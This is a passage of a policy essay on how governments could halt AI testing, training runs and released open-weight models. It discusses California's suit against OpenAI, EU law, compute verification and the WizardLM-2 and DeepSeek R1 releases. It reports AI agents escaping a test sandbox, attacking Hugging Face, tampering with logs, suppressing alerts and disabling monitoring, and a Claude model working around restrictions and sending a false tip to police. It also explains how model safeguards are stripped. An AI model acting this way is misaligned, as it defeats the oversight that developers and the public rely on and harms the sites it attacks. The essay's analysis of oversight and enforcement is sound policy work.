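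California may have had another route. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments from the company. One was to have an internal committee review the safety of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A breach might have given Bonta grounds to go to court. But the agreement binds only OpenAI, and he would first have had to learn of the breach.

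The halts that followed were voluntary. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and Anthropic later took a similar step (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI paused training again in late September. That week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Federal officials therefore had no clear power over internal use and little political support for seeking it.

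### California asks a court to act

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, asking a court to restrain internal testing. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* identifies the danger as OpenAI's "failure to adequately secure and monitor the testing" of its models. It argues that this failure is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large, and seeks abatement, the removal of the nuisance's cause. It also argues that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about its safeguards.

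The suit targets unsafe testing, and a judge could grant what Bonta wants without banning tests or training altogether. Bonta wants an order making OpenAI "change its ways" and give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge might tell OpenAI how to isolate its agents, how closely to monitor them and when to stop a test. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

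Nuisance law has an important advantage over market law here because it applies whether or not the company has sold anything, but it is much less useful in an emergency. Bonta filed his case four months after the attack, and no ruling had been reported as of early December 2026. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster than a final one, but still needs some evidence of what the company is doing.

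OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint alleges that it refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, each entity would owe $200,000. The court could count violations differently, but an injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

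Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups asked a court to halt further development at five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bonta has the better chance of winning an order, because he can point to a specific attack and ask for specific precautions. A judge asked to freeze the work of five companies would have to decide how much AI development the public should tolerate, a question most courts would rather leave to a legislature.

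### Anthropic cuts off its tests from the internet

Anthropic imposed a narrower halt on itself in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

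In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic, like OpenAI, was slow to notice what its model had done.

No regulator ordered the suspension, so Anthropic can end it at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check that it is complying. But the suspension's design would suit a halt order, because it stopped the arrangement that had caused the trouble and left Anthropic's staff free to use Claude for other work. It does make some tests less realistic, since many of the tasks people give to agents involve live websites.

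Cutting off the internet also helps only if the barrier holds. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents isolated too, but they got out through a service it had provided for installing software. An order that forbade internet access in tests would therefore need to require people or other AI agents to try to break the isolation before each major test. OpenAI now plans regular automated tests of this kind.

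### Why internal use is hard to halt

A regulator trying to halt internal use cannot count on the customers and app stores that help it close a market. OpenAI's research model had no customers, and only a few employees used it. Hugging Face knew someone had attacked it and disclosed the incident, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after the disclosure.

Even officials following the case could misunderstand it. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that 15 states were seeking answers about an experimental model that OpenAI had "released" in July, but the company had not released the research model. A halt order based on that description might have forbidden further distribution, which would have changed nothing.

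The prohibited work also shares computers with permitted work. OpenAI ran training and evaluation jobs in the same research environment, and to contain the incident it at first cut off outside network access for every job there. An outside authority would know less about which jobs were which, so its order would probably be even less selective. If the order covered only the research model, staff could continue with a derivative. OpenAI had to stop training and inference for derivative models separately.

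Internal use matters more as AI does more of the research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models. OpenAI judged its own agents and chose their tasks, so these figures don't mean that AI does 46 percent of the company's research.

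The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 per 250-day working year. The company's real cost is presumably lower. Use on this scale gives a developer a strong reason to resist any order that bars its staff from using its best model, and it would make a small amount of prohibited use hard to notice. A halt on public release alone could even speed up the next model, if the developer gave the spare computing power to its researchers. Some proposals would therefore cap automated research directly.

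### Does the EU's research exemption cover the tests?

The EU's AI Act is built mainly around products. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing.

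Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to sell. It also makes some sense as policy. Developers test dangerous abilities before release so that they can design safeguards, and a law that regulated every such test might discourage testing.

The exemption is weaker for models that a developer already sells. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 to outside companies in June, and Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 long before it sent the false tip to the police. If a model was on the EU market at the time, the developer can hardly say that its tests came before release. OpenAI could respond that its test version of GPT-5.6 had fewer safeguards than the one it sold. But the Commission's guidelines treat a company's later development of its model as part of a single lifecycle, which makes the two versions harder to separate. Article 55 also requires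 developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from development, as well as from sale and use.

Another argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act on real systems that belonged to other people. However, the act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the sandbox, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

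The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over models already on sale, but a difficult one over the research model, which did most of the damage. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. By the next day there were no reports that it had done so. If the Commission wins, the threat of a fine or a withdrawal might persuade OpenAI to test more safely, but withdrawing a model from the market would not by itself stop employees in San Francisco from testing another that is not on sale.

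### How a regulator could check

To enforce a halt on internal use, a regulator would need a list of every copy of the model's weights and a record of who was using each one. Access logs would normally show who was using a copy, but only if the company had remembered to include that copy. OpenAI's late discovery of another checkpoint suggests that even a company trying to shut down a model may not have a complete list.

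The agents must also be unable to alter the logs. Greenblatt reports that some agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator would therefore want copies of the logs on a separate system that neither the developer's agents nor its ordinary staff could change. Closer monitoring also requires more computing power. OpenAI's new system adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

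Inspectors could check the logs against compute accounts. The developer would record how many chips each job used and for how long, and an inspector could compare the total with what its data centres had available. A large undeclared job would leave a gap, but a small one might be hidden by the margin of error. If the accounts for 100,000 chips were accurate to within 1 percent, about 1,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. The method would therefore be better at detecting a hidden training run than at detecting a few researchers using a banned model.

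Inspectors on site could ask about particular jobs and check the answers against the records. METR's investigation is a small precedent. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and concentrated on one week of agent activity, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of the report's opening. OpenAI could redact what they published, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They were guests investigating a past event, whereas an inspector enforcing a halt would need a legal right of entry and would have to stay, or keep returning, until the halt ended.

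METR also wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Such a log might have helped OpenAI's managers. In early July, the company's incident responders did not understand the significance of the agents' message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

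Whistleblowers could fill some of the remaining gaps, as an informant did at Peach Bottom. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control, so some staff are willing to speak up. But if only a handful of people use a secret model, the company can easily guess who reported it, so legal protection is especially important. As agents take over more of the work, fewer employees may see enough to report.

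A blanket ban on internal use would be simpler to check than an order with exceptions, but it would stop useful safety work. OpenAI used its own models to search for weaknesses in its infrastructure after the break-in, and Anthropic could hardly have repaired Fable 5's safeguards in June without running the model. OpenAI restarts work with its affected models job by job, with limits on network access and closer monitoring. A regulator could similarly allow repairs and safety tests under supervision. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety test, so the regulator would have to set strict conditions for such tests.

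## Stopping a training run

An engineer can cancel a training run with one command. The scheduler, a program that assigns work to the chips, ends the calculation on every machine within minutes and frees the chips for other jobs. To resume, the engineer starts a new job, in the same data centre or another, that loads the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) and continues from that point in the training data. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden halt destroys at most an hour's work, so a halt order delays the run but leaves the saved progress intact.

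### The size of a checkpoint and the cost of waiting

Consider a model with one trillion weights. Its checkpoint has to hold more than the weights if training is to resume smoothly, because the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also keeps two running averages for each of them. A common arrangement, with an optimiser called Adam, gives these sizes:

| Contents | Bytes per weight | Total |
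|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| More precise copy, used for updates | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of recent adjustments | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

A 14-terabyte file fits on one large data-centre hard drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another site in about 19 minutes. Some developers store the optimiser's averages less precisely, which makes the file smaller. Someone who took only the 2-terabyte working copy could run the model immediately or continue training it, though the optimiser would have to rebuild its averages.

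Waiting costs more than moving. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips rented at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, and each extra dollar in the hourly rate adds $2.4 million a day. At $3, idle chips cost $7.2 million a day, or about $130 million over 18 days, the length of the June halt. In five weeks, the total would exceed the $250 million that the Peach Bottom shutdown cost over two years, ignoring inflation.

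The developer would pay that much only if the chips stood idle. If the order stopped one run but left the hardware available, the developer could use it to serve customers or train something else. A cheaper halt is easier for a regulator to impose and for a developer to accept, but the other work done on those chips may also improve a model.

### Why there is no single run to stop

Pre-training is still a large, distinct job, but developers now add much of a model's ability afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring program rates the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing power.

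DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is a well-documented example of a model improving substantially after pre-training. DeepSeek built R1 from a base model it had already trained. Reinforcement learning alone raised an early version's score on a mathematics competition from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. DeepSeek reported that the additional training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what the base model had needed. Stopping DeepSeek's next pre-training run that winter would not have stopped R1.

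Fine-tuning on selected examples can add skills with even less computation. Existing models also write problems, solutions and worked reasoning for later models to train on. During a halt on training, a developer could use its current models to generate this data and resume with a better dataset.

An order that covered all of this would have to forbid changing the weights of a named model or its derivatives by any method, and also forbid generating data for that purpose. Generating such data is hard to separate from ordinary business, because a developer may be able to train on answers that a model wrote for customers.

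### Orders about data

Privacy and consumer regulators have come closest to stopping AI training, but their orders concerned particular data or finished models.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X, the social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August. It made this commitment permanent on 4 September, and the court closed the case without ruling on it. The computation did not stop, and xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X first agreed to the suspension.

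Brazil's data-protection authority went further on 2 July 2024 by ordering Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI. The penalty was 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, which is less than two minutes' rent for the 100,000 chips in the example above. Like X, Meta lost some data but no computing time. It switched off some AI features in Brazil but kept developing models, and it released Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, on 23 July. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

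The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to destroy models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained face-recognition software on its users' photos without proper consent, and a 2021 settlement required it to delete both the software and the data. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar requirement in 2022 for algorithms built on children's data. These settlements removed finished models but did not stop any computation, and either company could have trained a replacement on lawfully obtained data.

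Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. Repeating that run would cost around $210 million in rent at the assumed price, excluding post-training. In December 2024 the EU's data-protection board concluded that privacy regulators can also order the deletion of a model built on unlawfully processed data. But these powers depend on a fault in the data, so a privacy regulator would have no reason to act against a dangerous model trained on properly licensed text.

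### Halts by the developers themselves

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of any government halting a frontier training run. The actual pauses have been voluntary.

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a two-week training pause in late July, after the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) instead describes a two-week pause in testing, and adds that some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI did not tell Reuters when the slowdown began. In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the company said only that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". A regulator could not have enforced a halt with such loose terms, because nobody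 outside OpenAI could tell which jobs it covered.

The second pause, after the escape of 20 September, was clearer, because OpenAI also stopped all inference on its most capable models. This was a sensible way to stop reinforcement learning, which requires inference. The company promised to wait until it had confirmed the repair and testers had attacked the system again.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself that it had met them. At Peach Bottom, the NRC sent in its own inspectors before judging that the plant had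 met the conditions for restarting.

Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh (2026), the start moved from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

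The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that a six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because other research and development continues while pre-training waits. Any such forecast is very uncertain, but the reasoning is sound. A company can lose much of its commercial lead in six weeks even if the delay barely changes when dangerous models arrive.

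### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had also signed it. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

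The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a halt. They believe the tools for a slowdown do not yet exist, SiliconANGLE reported. The letter is easier to support than a call for a pause, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that governments should be able to. But it leaves open who would use the tools and when.

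In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His outline of legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

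Two parts of the plan would work as halt orders. The first is a power to block the release, internal use or training of a frontier model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The second is a requirement that companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, which would give officials an opportunity to intervene.

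The second is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During the wait, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. The wait would not interrupt the run that produced the model or stop the developer from starting another with its older tools.

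Enforcing the wait would require judging what the new model was being used for. Amodei points out that developers have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data, and he wants a principled line between that and full self-improvement. The same employee might use the model for safety research in the morning and capability research in the afternoon. It would be much harder for an inspector to check the purpose of the work than to check whether the model was running.

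Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. Lifland's group estimated what each version would do if it applied to every improvement in a model:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, but they suggest that a repeated wait on using new models has a much larger effect than a single delay to pre-training, which fits the way developers now work. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research, the idea behind California's proposed research cap.

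He is less enthusiastic about the power to block training. He thinks the science of assessing AI risk is too immature to avoid disputed judgement calls, though he would still rather the government made them than the companies. Leaving these calls to the government is reasonable if officials have to publish their reasons and a court can review them. If the standard is an undefined term such as "unacceptable risk", the first developer refused would probably argue that the government had acted arbitrarily, as the drilling companies did in 2010.

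### Rivals at home and abroad

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if all slowed down, but each gains by continuing while the others stop. After OpenAI's August pause, Altman wrote that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A law binding every American developer would solve this problem within the United States, whereas voluntary pauses cannot reliably do so.

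A halt order would not bind developers in China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since unilateral restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Amodei shares this concern and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

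*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This argument is persuasive for companies that mainly follow American work, but weaker for one that can make its own advances. The speed with which Kimi K3 caught up suggests that an American lead may last only months.

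The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it negotiates a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. Amodei appears to think a much shorter domestic slowdown could be enough. A 60-day halt is a reasonable tool if Amodei is right, but it can only provide time for diplomacy if Lifland is right.

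### Detecting a run

A very large run is hard to hide physically. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips might draw 150 megawatts, about a seventh of the output of one Peach Bottom reactor. A regulator could identify a data centre of that size from its electricity supply, but would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two basic checks. Inspectors can visit data centres and count the chips, and they can re-run declared work to confirm that it happened as the developer described. To make the second check practical, an inspector could choose short stretches of training at random, load the checkpoint from the start of each, repeat the calculation with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, 60 random checks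 would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

The comparison is complicated because the same software can give slightly different results from one run to the next, for instance when chips add numbers in a different order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers how to control this variation for inference, how to account for computing power when a developer performs the same operations twice, and how to detect deliberately weakened chips.

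Re-running also has a more basic limitation for a halt, because it can show that a developer did the work it declared but not that it did nothing else. Showing that requires compute accounts, in which a 1 percent error could hide 1,000 of 100,000 chips. Those chips would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer could not hide a frontier pre-training run on them. But they could repeat R1's additional training in six days.

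Monitoring network traffic is also most useful for detecting pre-training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. Reinforcement learning looks more like serving customers, because many machines spend most of their time generating answers. Monitoring would therefore be good at confirming a delay to pre-training, which is the kind of halt that achieves least in Lifland's model.

Much of this research assumes a more difficult opponent than a domestic regulator would face. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a state that spends billions of dollars on cheating. California or the federal government could demand a company's invoices, question its staff under oath and protect informants. An American developer might still hide a small training run, but it would struggle to hide a new frontier model for long because it would eventually want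 to sell the model.

### Moving, stockpiling and splitting the work

If a halt order covers the model at every site, sending the checkpoint abroad could breach both the order and any export control on the weights. If the developer rents its chips, the government could also tell compute providers to cut off its access.

No cloud provider can cut off a company or state that owns its chips. Blocking further sales would not affect the chips it already has, which can remain useful for years. The best response to stockpiling is to register chips early, because an inspector who does not know how many chips a buyer started with cannot tell whether any are missing. Stockpiling is a larger problem for a treaty with China than for a halt on a listed American company whose suppliers have records of every delivery.

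Distributed training would let a developer split a run between several smaller sites, but distance normally makes this very slow. In the one-trillion-weight example, the sites might have to exchange 2 terabytes of updates after every step. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection that takes 160 seconds, while the step itself might take 10. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the same transfer would add only about 3 percent to the running time.

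In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 chips across three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 of California's frontier threshold. In 2025 the company applied reinforcement learning to a model three times as large, using chips that outside contributors supplied. Reinforcement learning suits this setup particularly well because each machine can generate its attempts alone and send back only the results.

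If a developer split a training run across twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, each site would draw about 7.5 megawatts and be much harder to pick out than one giant campus. The developer would still need 100,000 chips and the staff to run them. Splitting the run would mainly defeat a rule that applied only to large data centres, so an order should count the computation a developer performs on a model across all its sites.

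### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks calls the company's strategy "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), he accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Sacks made this argument before the November plan and has repeated it since.

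The concern about costs is reasonable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. Evaluators inside a company and a risk assessment for every run would be a bigger burden for a firm of 50 people, but such a firm cannot usually rent 100,000 chips. Rules that applied only above a high threshold of computation or capability would never cover most start-ups, though they would cover a well-funded new competitor.

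The waiting period fits the accusation poorly because it would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would therefore restrain whichever company was ahead, and by most measures Anthropic is at or near the front. The power to block training is easier to abuse, because an established company with friends in government could lobby them to stop a rival's run. Amodei's defined process would reduce that risk, especially if the agency had to treat similar models alike.

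Motives are hard to judge from outside. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Anthropic warns about AI while spending billions to advance it, and Sacks and other White House advisers come from Silicon Valley investment circles. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November essay. Investors may have expected the rules to protect the company, or decided that a six-week delay would do it little harm.

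## Weights that have already been released

A company ordered to halt a training run or close an API still controls its model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer that has published the weights has given up that control and cannot recall them. A halt order binds people the government can identify, and nobody has a full list of who holds a copy. The site that hosted the file may know which internet addresses downloaded it, but it has no record of copies passed on afterwards.

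### Copying and running a trillion-weight model

Users often store weights less precisely to save space, which usually reduces quality slightly. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second line can copy it in about 67 minutes, and a 100-megabit-per-second home connection in about 11 hours.

Running the model is harder than copying it. The model runs at good speed only if the chips' own memory can hold all the weights, with some room left for the user's text. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips has enough memory, at 640 gigabytes. Renting that server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month, at the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier. Buying one costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

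Someone who can accept slow output can run a large model more cheaply, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A computer with 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory could hold such a model and would have to read about 16 gigabytes per token. If its memory supplied 400 gigabytes a second, it could write at most 25 tokens a second. That might be fast enough for one person but not for a business with thousands of customers. The cost of the hardware therefore keeps casual users from running the largest models at home, but a criminal group could afford it.

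### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, a family of language models, within hours of publishing it. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia had released the models with documentation dated 15 April 2024. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, company policy required approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether a model will do harmful things such as produce violent or disturbing content. The team removed the files, saying it had "accidentally missed" the test.

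404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported the following week that several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft withdrew it and had soon posted it again on GitHub and Hugging Face. The few hours it was available were enough, since the smallest version has seven billion weights, takes up about 14 gigabytes at full precision, and downloads in about two minutes on a gigabit line. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company was offering the largest version to its customers that same week, after Microsoft had withdrawn it, and had run its own toxicity test.

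Microsoft had released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell the work and describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. One re-upload on Hugging Face has the same licence and a note that Microsoft took the original files down. The user amazingvince posted another copy under the name *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that its researchers had no authority to grant the licence, but it would have had to make that argument against everyone who had relied on the licence.

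Microsoft withdrew its model because of a missed procedure, not a known danger, and no government was involved, so other sites had little reason to help. They would probably cooperate more if officials warned them that a model could help someone build a weapon. But a government order would almost certainly come later than Microsoft's withdrawal did, since officials would first have to learn of the danger and find a legal basis for acting.

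### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Italy acted against DeepSeek's chatbot ten days later. South Korea's privacy regulator had the app removed from local app stores between February and April, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices. People in all four places could still download R1 from Hugging Face, and Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their own clouds before the end of January.

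Most of these bans were about data, so they did not fail just because copies of R1 remained available. The Italian and Korean regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled personal information, and a copy of R1 on a server in Milan sends nothing to China. But a government worried about the model's abilities would have had to go after the copies, and soon also the models derived from it. DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which could run on a phone. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on which R1 had followed Chinese censorship. An order that named only R1 might not have covered any of these models.

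### What an order can still reach

The developer can delete its own download page the day it receives the order. Once the weights have been public for a few hours, however, deleting the page mainly affects people who have not yet heard of the model.

An order to a large hosting site would do more. Hugging Face is an American company, which Nvidia has bought, so the US government could easily order it to remove models. The site can find exact copies by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. However, compressing or retraining a model changes its files, so the site would have to find those versions by name or by testing them. It has enforced its own rules inconsistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the site took down a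 version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The version's maker had advertised it for "offensive cyber". A month later the same maker still had another version of GLM-5.3 on the site with its safeguards removed, and claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

Safeguards are easy to remove because a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found this in 2024, and also found that models were much more likely to answer without that part. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 in June, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same to downloaded copies, because the person running a copy decides which filters to keep.

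Most people and businesses do not own a server that can run open-weight models, so they use them through a cloud company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act on misuse. Moonshot also has some influence over large hosting businesses, because the licence for its newer model, Kimi K3, requires them to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

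A government can also stop the developer from releasing updates. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A ban on updates would gradually make the old copies less attractive to businesses, but it would matter little to an attacker whose current model is already good enough.

Governments have the most control over their own use of released models. Sharma notes that the annual defence bill of December 2025 required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Bank supervisors could impose a similar ban on the firms they inspect.

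These are rough estimates of how much each measure would slow people down:

| Target of the order | Ordinary user | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's download page | Minutes, to find another copy | Almost no delay |
| Large hosting sites | Many would give up | Hours, to find a file-sharing network or a foreign site |
| Cloud companies serving the model | Most would switch to another model | Days, to rent or buy a server and install a copy |
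| Future updates | Little effect at first, more over months | Little effect if the current version is good enough |
| Governments and regulated firms | Stops use at work | None |

Together, the measures could make a popular model obscure. That would reduce careless misuse and make it harder to build a business on the model. Hosting sites in other countries, including ModelScope, which Alibaba runs from China, would remain a problem.

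### The exclusion for published software

US export rules generally do not apply to published software, which is software available to the public without restrictions on redistribution. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule excluded weights the developer had publicly released. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

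The Commerce Department could plausibly block a planned release by sending the developer an "is informed" letter as late as the day before, while the weights are still unpublished. By the day after the release, the weights would be published software, which the rules don't cover.

The exclusion comes from the department's own regulations, so the department could narrow it. That exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files that let a 3D printer make a gun. Another exception for dangerous weights would give officials a basis for ordering American sites to take them down. But Just Security warns that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight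 Models* that such controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

Blocking Americans from downloading a foreign model would be harder still. Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing.

### Gun files and free speech

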